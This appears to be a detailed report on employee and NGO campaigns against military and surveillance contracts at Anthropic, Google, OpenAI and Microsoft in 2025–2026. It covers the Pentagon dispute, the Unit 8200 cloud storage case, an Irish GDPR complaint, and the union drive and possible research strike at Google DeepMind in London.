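The 2026 letters arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's Claude was then the only frontier model in the Pentagon's classified operations. In January Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes these dates from a court opinion.

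President Donald Trump told all government departments to stop using Claude. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label allowed the Pentagon to bar contractors from using Claude in their military work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for speaking out. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the second covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. Anthropic then asked all the judges of the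 Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless that court reverses its ruling, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic faced its deadline, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Staff at both companies signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing the two uses that Anthropic had ruled out.

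The signatories thought the Pentagon was playing the companies against each other. Each company might accept a contract for fear that its rival would take the business. They hoped this fear would fade once people at both companies saw how many of their counterparts agreed with them. A public letter can show this, but it cannot bind executives. The companies' leaders might have solved the problem by promising each other to turn the Pentagon down, but such an agreement between competitors could have broken antitrust law.

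The letter's organisers did not work for either company. They confirmed that each signatory was a current employee and let people withhold their names from the public list. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* gave the earliest count, 175 people from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By 28 February, 573 people from Google and 93 from OpenAI had signed, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March, and Lovely later counted almost 1,000 from Google and over 100 from OpenAI. Google's parent company has about 190,000 employees, so the Google signatories made up roughly 0.5% of its staff, a tenth of the share that had opposed Maven.

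More than 100 Google AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same limits. Dean had posted that mass surveillance violates the US Constitution. Employees of Google and OpenAI also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They filed in a personal capacity, which let them support a competitor without claiming to speak for their employers.

### OpenAI signs

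Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his staff he was seeking a Pentagon contract with the same safeguards Anthropic wanted. Soon after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI signed a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Its researchers protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

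The protests may have improved the wording of OpenAI's contract. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. But OpenAI published only a small part of it, and other clauses might weaken the guarantee. The employees' influence also cannot be separated from that of customers, who could cancel their subscriptions quickly and without risk.

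### Unions and staff groups join in

On 27 February seven unions and staff groups with members at Amazon, Google and Microsoft asked the three companies to reject the Pentagon's terms and to tell workers about contracts with immigration and border agencies. *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, 2026) reproduces their statement, the first they issued jointly. The signatories included the Communications Workers of America, a large American union; No Tech for Apartheid; and the British union branch for DeepMind staff.

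Amazon and Microsoft mattered because they had invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI and hosted government data. The groups also worried about surveillance of people "here and abroad". Anthropic's surveillance limit, which the joint letter had adopted, protected only Americans. Even if Google had accepted this limit, the Pentagon could still have used Gemini to watch people in London, where many DeepMind staff live.

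Four of the seven groups signed a second statement on 30 March with two new partners. They asked Congress to stop agencies buying personal data from brokers without a warrant, and to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. This change of target was sensible because, when a contract allows any lawful use, a new law can narrow it without the supplier's consent. However, changing the law takes far longer than negotiating a contract.

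### The April letter to Sundar Pichai

By April Google was close to an agreement that would put Gemini on classified networks. DeepMind employees coordinated a new letter to Pichai and sent it on 27 April. They went further than the February signatories by asking him to refuse all classified work. They also wanted Google to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz (2026).

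The employees had a practical reason for opposing all classified work. The Pentagon's classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google cannot see what users ask its models or what they do with the answers, and therefore cannot stop forbidden uses.

The Irish Times reported more than 560 signatures. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported over 600 on the same day, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan a week later that there were around a thousand. About two-fifths of the signatories worked in Google's AI division and a similar share in its cloud business, which sells the models to governments. About 20 were directors, vice-presidents or held similar rank. Two-thirds let the organisers publish their names, and the others stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

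One organiser claimed "almost total consensus" at DeepMind against the programme. The signatures cannot confirm this, since two-fifths of the 560 signatures is only about 225 people. But the count may understate the opposition. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said some colleagues did not know about the letter or the deal, because management had not told them about the negotiations.

The letter also came too late, because Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on the day employees sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to stop the deal from inside the company. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, he later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. If he is right, staff who trusted those assurances missed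 the weeks when a public letter might have had the most effect.

The agreement allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the Pentagon should not use them for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers who spoke to Nolan thought this language did not legally bind the Pentagon. Bullock reads the agreement as requiring Google to remove any safety filter that blocks a lawful use the government wants.

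### The case for the contracts

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied to staff in a memo the next day. He wrote that Google had worked proudly with defence departments since its earliest days (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). He argued that continued work with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He agreed that today's AI was unsuitable for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but did not explain how Google would know if the Pentagon used it for either.

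The Pentagon objects to suppliers setting any limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of its research, complained in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. He reasoned that weapons makers are part of the military's supply chain, so a model they cannot use is a risk to that chain. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. The two limits at the centre of the dispute were much narrower than he suggested. Still, the military has good reason to worry about a supplier that might refuse a task mid-operation. The appeals court in Washington accepted a version of this argument, because Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory change it through updates.

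Supporters of the contracts can also argue that an elected government should decide which lawful uses are acceptable, since voters cannot remove a company's executives or its engineers. This is probably the best argument against the letters. It is weaker where the law has not caught up with the technology. For example, American agencies can legally buy location records and other personal data from brokers, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life, but few voters have had a chance to approve or reject this practice.

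There is a similar gap between the rules on weapons and their use. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. But they can already help people on the ground choose targets. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the BBC that nobody can properly check hundreds of AI-selected targets in a short time. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, has questioned whether the military's haste is compromising its testing.

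### Why the letters failed

OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed with the Pentagon before Google did, and by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the Pentagon wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on one. A refusal by Google would therefore have done the Pentagon little harm. But Google withdrew from Maven in 2018 even though Palantir was willing to take it over. The presence of rivals explains why Google could not have stopped the military's plans, and it gave managers a convenient answer to their staff, but it does not explain why Google wanted the work.

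Government pressure had increased much more. Officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to force Anthropic to supply its models. Google's managers then saw the government try to bar Anthropic from all federal business. A similar ban would have endangered Google's other government contracts, and the California ruling that such treatment was illegal came four months after Google signed. But pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because Google won its share of the Pentagon's cloud business in 2022 and dropped its commitment against weapons work a year before the dispute.

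Google also had less reason to fear losing staff. Technology companies had laid off many people since 2018, and Laura Nolan said executives now hoped AI might replace engineers. Tan points out that the people who build frontier models still have a lot of leverage, but few of them used it. Turner left in June, and a Google director resigned over the contracts the same month. Liguori and the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch left DeepMind in October. A company of Google's size can replace four people who leave over five months, even if some replacements are hard to find.

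None of the letters threatened a strike or a mass resignation, which made them easy to ignore. The Maven letter still succeeded, but that depended on managers who cared what their employees thought of them and who had only a contract worth a few million dollars to protect. By 2026 Google's government business was far bigger and a refusal might have brought reprisals, while ignoring a letter still brought only some bad publicity. The different outcomes seem best explained by this increase in what Google stood to lose by giving way. To overcome it, staff would have had to threaten serious disruption, such as stopping work on Gemini.

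Google's managers still refused some military work. On 11 February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had been doing well. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but records Bloomberg saw showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The 2026 staff letters cannot have caused this, since they all came later. The norms that the Maven protest helped create may have survived in the review process after disappearing from the published principles. Leaving a contest is also much easier than refusing a customer's standard terms.

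The day after Google announced the agreement, Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stage what she called a personal sick-out. She worked on electricity grids, so her absence cannot have delayed any work the Pentagon wanted. After she resigned, she told Democracy Now! that petitions had not been enough and staff should have gone on strike. Many of her colleagues in London had reached a similar conclusion by May, when they voted to unionise.

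## The campaign against Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military

Protests at Microsoft had a more concrete result than the 2026 letters at Google and OpenAI. In September 2025 the company cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using. Staff had been campaigning for more than a year, and journalists had published evidence from inside the company seven weeks earlier. But the unit had apparently moved its data elsewhere by then, and Microsoft kept most of its business with the Israeli military.

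Microsoft sells to Israel's Ministry of Defense, which uses Azure, Microsoft's platform for renting storage and computing power. Microsoft has no part in Project Nimbus, which involves Google and Amazon.

### From a petition to an occupied office

Microsoft employees founded No Azure for Apartheid in the spring of 2024 and began collecting signatures. The group wants Microsoft to cut its ties with Israel and be open about its business with the Israeli military, as Davies and Abraham report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (2026). By mid-2025 the group reported more than 1,500 employee signatures, which was less than 1% of the workforce.

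On 24 October 2024 the group held a vigil at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, for Palestinians killed in Gaza. That evening the company dismissed two of the organisers, Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed. Mohamed, an Egyptian, had about two months to find another employer to take over his work visa or leave the United States.

The following February, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of October 2023, according to AP's later article *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. Protesters then turned to Microsoft's public events. On 4 April 2025 two engineers, Ibtihal Aboussad and Vaniya Agrawal, interrupted executives at the company's 50th anniversary celebration. In May another engineer, Joe Lopez, shouted at the chief executive, Satya Nadella, during a speech at the annual developers'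 conference. Microsoft dismissed Aboussad and Lopez, and ended Agrawal's employment a few days before her resignation was due to take effect.

Microsoft (2025) published its first formal answer on 15 May. It had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In July, 60 investors asked for a review of how the company monitored customers who might misuse its AI.

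On 6 August journalists reported that the Israeli military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft called the claims "additional and precise allegations" and hired the law firm Covington & Burling on 15 August to investigate them. Protesters put up tents at the headquarters on 19 August, and the next day police arrested 18 of them. On 26 August seven people, two of them current employees, occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft dismissed both employees and, within days, two more who had taken part in the earlier protest.

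### Millions of phone calls in European data centres

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call jointly conducted the August investigation. The reporters used leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. They described a system belonging to Unit 8200, the military's electronic surveillance agency.

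Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but the unit wanted to keep those of millions of people. Its commander met Nadella in late 2021 to discuss using Azure. The system began operating in 2022, according to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The leaked documents did not show how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

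Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Saving lives is a reason to intercept suspects' calls, but it hardly justifies keeping almost everyone's calls. One officer said that when his colleagues lacked a good reason to arrest somebody, they searched the archive for one.

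Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. It said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

### What Microsoft stopped and what it still sells

Smith told staff of the decision on 25 September 2025 in an email that Microsoft published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The company had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions held by the Ministry of Defense, including some cloud storage and AI services that one unit used. The investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, such as records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel.

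Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI, including translation, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026. The contract was due to expire in 2026, and Microsoft was reportedly hoping to renew it, according to Yahoo Finance's *Microsoft fires head of its Israeli subsidiary over surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). Nasr objected that the "vast majority" of the business was intact, in a statement that TechYes reproduces.

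The withdrawal may not have interrupted the surveillance. According to a Guardian extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. As with Project Maven, another supplier was available. Amazon did not comment.

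Microsoft's investigators never looked at the recordings either. The company says it does not open customers' files in such an inquiry, so the investigators worked from its own accounts, emails and messages. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) criticises this approach because it leaves unclear what the military stored and how it used the material. Microsoft has good reason to protect its customers' privacy, but this policy makes it hard to discover a breach unless an insider reports it.

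In the June summary, Microsoft promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts and closer supervision of employees with foreign security clearances. Some staff at the Israeli subsidiary had served in Unit 8200 or were still reservists in it. Davies and Abraham report that senior managers worried these employees had not told headquarters everything they knew.

### The dispute over the dismissals

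Microsoft maintains that it dismissed people for their conduct. It told Aboussad that she could have raised her concerns privately with a manager but had instead sought notoriety and maximum disruption. After protesters occupied Smith's office, the company cited serious breaches of policy and a threat to safety. Smith told reporters that the protesters had kept people out of their offices and hidden phones there as listening devices. The company said much less about the two organisers of the 2024 vigil, on grounds of privacy.

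The protesters replied that they had raised their concerns privately and the company had not listened. Nasr and Mohamed said their vigil was much like the charity events Microsoft allows staff to hold at work. In May 2025 employees found that the company's email system was blocking messages containing words such as "Gaza" and "Palestine". Microsoft said it was trying to reduce mass political emails to people who had not asked for them. Anna Hattle, one of the two employees who lost their jobs over the occupation, accused the company of misleading its own workers about what it supplied to Israel.

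Most employers would dismiss someone who occupied an executive's office, and American law generally allows them to. The dismissals over the vigil are harder to defend because the vigil was peaceful and interrupted no one's speech. They may also have encouraged more disruptive protests, since employees could conclude that a quiet one was no safer.

### Why Microsoft acted

Nasr pointed out that the decision came within a month of the occupation. The August protests may have hurried Microsoft's review, but they cannot have started it, because the company opened it 11 days before the occupation and four days before anyone put up a tent. A year of petitions and interrupted speeches had not stopped any service, and in May the company had reported finding nothing wrong.

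The published documents had a much greater effect. Smith thanked the Guardian and explained that some of the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not obtain without looking at its customer's files. General reports earlier in the year had described an increase in sales, but the August report named a unit, a type of data and a country, which Microsoft could check against its own records.

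Some of this evidence came from staff. The reporters interviewed people at Microsoft and obtained internal files, though nobody has shown that the sources belonged to No Azure for Apartheid. Employees probably influenced the decision more by giving reporters information than by disrupting events. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that researches companies' links to Israel, also attributes the decision to the journalists' revelations. The protests may still have helped keep reporters and investors interested.

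Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which gave the company a reason to act without taking a position on the war. The terms also help explain why the withdrawal was so narrow, since Microsoft could treat the surveillance as one customer's breach of contract and go on selling everything else. They do not explain the timing, because the system had been running for three years without Microsoft enforcing them against the unit.

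Conceding also cost Microsoft little. It had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, compared with total revenue of $281.7 billion in its latest financial year alone. The unit was also already leaving Microsoft by September.

Microsoft may also have worried about European courts, although Smith's email did not mention them. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The best evidence that Microsoft took this risk seriously comes from the spring of 2026. Yahoo Finance, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported that the company investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had exposed it to legal liability in Europe. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, then left along with several other managers, and Microsoft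 France took over temporarily. These events happened well after the withdrawal, so they cannot show what the executives were thinking in September 2025.

### The complaint in Dublin

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company's operations in the EU, wherever the people whose data it handles live. A Palestinian in Gaza who has never been to Europe can therefore complain about recordings stored in a data centre in the Netherlands. European law would hardly have applied if the recordings had stayed on a military server in Israel. The complaint goes to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which is Microsoft's lead regulator for the whole EU because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland (Al-Monitor, 2025).

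On 3 December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights NGO, filed a 25-page complaint with Ireland's data protection regulator, with support from the campaign group Ekō. The council is acting for Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank and for people in the EU who often talk to them. A senior barrister, Éamonn Conlon, helped draft the complaint without charge, according to Irish Legal News' *Irish data watchdog urged to investigate Microsoft’s work for IDF*.

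Whistleblowers at Microsoft gave the council screenshots of internal systems, which purportedly show that the company raised the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once and that a bulk transfer to Israel began the day after the Guardian's report. Microsoft opened its review eight days into the transfer. The council alleges that by then the company had helped to put the evidence out of European regulators' reach. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that the ministry chose to move it and that the transfer did not impede the investigation. Cloud customers often ask for higher limits, so the increase alone does not prove that anyone at Microsoft wanted to hide something.

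The complaint also covers Al Minasseq, a system that may still be running. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*, the complaint alleges that Azure hosts important parts of the system, which the council describes as central to Israel's control of Palestinians' movement.

The council asked for a fine in the GDPR's upper range, which goes up to 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. For Microsoft that would be about $11 billion, though a fine near this size is very unlikely. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, renting European servers does not by itself bring a foreign customer under the GDPR, and the company that stores the customer's data has only a limited set of duties. The council therefore has to show that Microsoft Ireland broke one of those duties, or that it had enough control over the data to have wider ones.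 However, the authorities also warn in the guidance that Europe must not become a "data haven" for unethical processing.

In December 2025 the commission said it was assessing the complaint. A year later it had announced neither a formal inquiry nor a decision. The commission is often slow. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited* describes an unrelated and much simpler case, in which someone asked Microsoft for their personal data in August 2020 and the commission ruled in September 2025. It also received 45% more new cases in 2025 than the year before, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report For 2025* (2026). Campaigners have meanwhile turned to politicians. Uplift's *Special Dáil briefing this Wednesday* (2026) asked supporters to get their members of parliament to attend a briefing on 4 November about Microsoft's Dublin data centre.

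In the council's separate lawsuit over Microsoft's advertising business, the Irish High Court held in 2026 that a company must demonstrate its compliance once a claimant has established that a particular GDPR duty applies, according to William Fry's *High Court Judgment On GDPR Representative Actions* (2026). The claimant must still do more than allege a breach, but the ruling could help claimants in disputes over cloud services, where the company has nearly all the records.

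### What NGOs can do for staff

Employees see only their own part of a company and usually know little about what happens to the people its products affect. NGOs can research this by comparing a leaked file with the testimony of people under surveillance, or by following the same customer from one supplier to the next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote to Microsoft, Google and Amazon about their work for Israel, and reports that neither Google nor Amazon gave a substantive reply. Staff at those two companies can at least cite the lack of a substantive reply when managers tell them to trust the internal process.

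NGOs can find lawyers who will work for free, as the Irish council did, or pay for a case, as Foxglove has for the Kenyan content moderators. They can also bring claims that staff could not. Under the GDPR, an NGO can act for someone else in a complaint about that person's phone calls, which a Microsoft engineer in Redmond has no standing to make.

Publicity from NGOs can also prolong a dispute. The day after the September decision, Amnesty International asked Microsoft to review all its contracts with Israel. The Palestinian-led movement to boycott Israel has put Microsoft and its Xbox games business on its list of targets, which gives customers a way to join the campaign.

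Shareholder proposals can get a response from directors who can ignore a petition. Under the American rules in force in 2025, someone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years could put a proposal to its annual meeting. Many Microsoft employees own shares and could file one themselves, but an NGO or a religious investor can do so without risking a job. The 60 investors who wrote to Microsoft in July 2025 held shares worth $80 million, roughly 0.002% of the company. They proposed that Microsoft report on whether its human rights checks on customers worked. The proposal failed at the December meeting, and it would not have bound the board if it had passed. Even so, the directors had to answer it in writing, and large funds had to decide how to vote. Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it would support a human rights proposal at the same meeting.

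### Objections to outside help

An NGO's aims may be broader than those of the staff it helps. An engineer might object to storing millions of private calls but see nothing wrong with protecting Israeli hospitals from hackers. She might hesitate to join a campaign that calls for cutting every tie and accuses her employer of genocide. A successful campaign could also harm staff without harming the NGO. If Microsoft moved work out of Ireland to escape the Irish regulator, some of the company's more than 6,000 employees there could lose their jobs.

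Colleagues may also stop seeing the campaign as their own. Five of the seven people who occupied Smith's office did not work for Microsoft at the time, although some had before. This let the company treat the occupation as a break-in by outsiders. A staff group can limit the problem by deciding its own demands, as No Azure for Apartheid says it does, and letting NGOs make theirs separately. But most employees will read about both sets of demands in the same news report and may not notice the difference.

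The third danger is that the source will be fired. An internal screenshot can identify the person who took it, because companies record who opens which file. An NGO that publishes one puts its source's career at much greater risk than its own reputation. Getting good legal advice before sharing anything outside the company reduces this risk, though legal protection depends on the country and on who receives the information. The Irish council gave its screenshots to a regulator and said the whistleblowers were willing to speak to officials, which is probably safer for them than giving interviews.

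Microsoft now offers its staff an alternative, a channel called Trusted Technology Review for anonymously reporting misuse of its products. The channel might have helped in 2022 if an engineer in the Netherlands had noticed something headquarters did not know, but it is much less useful to people who object to contracts headquarters has already approved. No Azure for Apartheid was protesting outside the company's San Francisco conference in June 2026, the same week Microsoft declared its inquiry complete.

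## The union drive at Google DeepMind in London

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are using labour law to seek what their letters to Sundar Pichai did not achieve. On 12 November 2026 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on union recognition in Britain, to start a process that could force Google to bargain with them. The unions have requested a staff ballot, but by the start of December there were no reports that one had been ordered.

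The drive began in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped its commitment not to build AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The same unions were already active elsewhere in the company. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the grievances behind a campaign across Google UK, including the 2023 mass layoffs and concerns about pay and disciplinary procedures. The two unions had earlier applied to the Central Arbitration Committee over Google UK, as its *CAC Outcome* (2025) records, but in May 2026 the company still recognised no union in Britain.

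### From a members' vote to an application

In the spring of 2026, DeepMind staff who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Many news reports described this as a vote by DeepMind's staff to unionise. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was correct in that the wider workforce had not voted. People who have already joined a union are likely to want their employer to recognise it, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff wanted.

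In early May the CWU and Unite, a large union with members in many industries, wrote to the head of Google UK and gave the company ten working days to respond. Google refused on 19 May but offered to talk through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service. The two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate and could extend that period, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could go to the Committee.

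The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left them to personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith throughout. The unions applied to the Committee nearly six months after the refusal. The organisers expected a ballot within months and emailed all DeepMind's British staff on the day of the application to urge them to vote.

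Reports disagree about how many people the union would represent. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200 in the London office. Rounding or recruitment may explain some of the difference in numbers. Which staff are included matters more, because a group limited to product roles might leave out some of the researchers Google would find hardest to replace.

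### What the staff want

The staff want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries using its AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They also want the company to restore its old commitment on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse to work on projects they think are immoral. One employee argued that even administrative uses help a military kill more cheaply and efficiently.

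The right to refuse would probably cost Google the least, since the company could keep its customers and give the work to someone else. Ending the military contracts would cost it revenue and might lead the US government to retaliate. The cost of an ethics body would depend on whether managers had to follow its advice.

The unions mentioned none of this in their formal request to Google. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that they asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays.

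### How a union wins recognition

The Committee first decides whether to accept the application. The unions must show that at least 10% of the bargaining unit, the group they want to represent, are members, which means 120 people in a unit of 1,200. Because the CWU and Unite applied jointly, they must also show that they will cooperate with each other.

Until April 2026, a union at this stage also had to persuade the Committee that most of the unit would probably support recognition, and unions often collected petitions as evidence. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that test, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

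The employer and the unions then try to agree on the bargaining unit. If they cannot, the Committee decides, and it must consider whether the unit is compatible with effective management. In the year to March 2026 it decided 13 such cases and accepted the union's proposal in nine. Google might argue for a much larger unit. If the Committee included all 7,000 of Google's British staff, the unions would need 700 members instead of 120, and would have to win over thousands of people outside DeepMind.

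If more than half of the unit are union members, the unions can ask for recognition without a ballot. The Committee granted this in 16 cases that year and held 11 ballots. The DeepMind organisers are preparing for a vote, which suggests that union members are not a majority of the unit.

If 600 people in a unit of 1,200 vote, with 320 in favour and 280 against, the unions win because they now need only a simple majority of the votes. Before 6 April 2026 they would have lost with the same result, because they also needed the support of 40% of the whole unit, or 480 people. Opponents who don't vote therefore no longer help the employer.

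On a very low turnout, 101 votes to 99 would be enough to win, but Google could then easily argue that its staff did not want a union. The organisers told Steinhorn they hope more than half the office will vote.

The DeepMind unions could lose a ballot even with a high turnout. In November 2026 staff at the British studios of Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, rejected a union by 75.3% to 24.7% on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). In a unit of 1,200, the same percentages would mean about 276 votes for the union and 842 against. If the DeepMind unions lost, they would have to wait three years before applying again for substantially the same group.

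The process can also be slow. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge on 15 May 2025, and more than a year passed before the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to it. During such a delay, an employer can hire enough people to dilute the union's support. Ministers planned to prevent this from late 2026 by fixing the size of the unit on the day the Committee receives the application.

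### Why bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays

Parliament created this procedure in 1999 as a compromise between unions and employers, many of whom opposed compulsory recognition. It limited the bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, and the 2025 Act did not extend the list. A recognised union could make Google attend meetings on these subjects, and could go to court if it refused, but Google would not have to agree to anything.

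According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's managers rely on this limit to argue that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. They are right about what the law can compel, but an employer can agree to discuss more, and employers sometimes do. The agreement that Rockstar's staff voted down would have covered pensions, which the compulsory list leaves out, and given staff a right to be consulted on AI and layoffs.

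A recognised union at DeepMind could offer to accept a smaller pay rise in exchange for a clause on military work. Its members might agree to this because they are well paid. Google could refuse, but it would then have to explain to its staff why it preferred to pay them more. The deal would depend on how many members cared more about the clause than the money, which would soon become clear in a pay negotiation.

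Staff can also ask for information through a separate procedure. Under regulations from 2004, 2% of a company's employees (about 140 people at Google UK) can generally request formal arrangements for information and consultation, unless the company already has them. The standard arrangements cover the probable development of the company's activities, which might include a large new line of government business. However, the company may withhold confidential information if disclosing it would cause serious harm, and Google would surely claim that disclosing a classified contract would do so.

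### What a research strike would involve

Some DeepMind staff are considering a research strike, in which they would stop making significant improvements to core products such as Gemini. For example, a researcher might fix a fault in the current model but decline to run experiments for the next one.

Sofia Liguori, who was part of the union drive before she resigned and made her contract terms public, told Steinhorn that AI companies cannot withstand strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance. A research strike would not interrupt that maintenance, so Gemini's users would notice nothing at first. The damage to Google would appear months later, if a rival's model had overtaken Gemini. The strikers would therefore need patience, and Google would have time to move the experiments to California.

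They would also have to decide what counts as a significant improvement. Fixing a fault can make a model better, and a new safety test can show how to train a more capable one. If the union defined the forbidden work loosely, managers and strikers would argue over individual tasks. A rule such as "no new training runs" would be easier to follow but would also forbid some harmless work.

### When British law would protect the strikers

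A union that calls a strike is asking workers to break their contracts, and an employer could normally get a court to stop it. The law protects the union if it is acting in a trade dispute, which means a dispute between workers and their own employer that is wholly or mainly about certain subjects. These include terms of employment, the allocation of work, dismissals and union recognition, but not what a customer does with the product.

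A 1977 case resembles DeepMind's quite closely. A broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the union's action because the dispute did not concern the staff's own employment. But one of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that the union might have had a trade dispute if it had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

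DeepMind staff could follow his suggestion by demanding a right to refuse military work and striking only if Google turned them down. Later judgments give this approach mixed support. In a 1982 case about the seafarers' federation, the ITF, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot create a trade dispute just by asking the employer to add an unrelated demand to its contracts. In 2003 the House of Lords took a generous view of what counts as a trade dispute when teachers refused to teach a disruptive pupil, because the dispute was about what their employer could require them to do.

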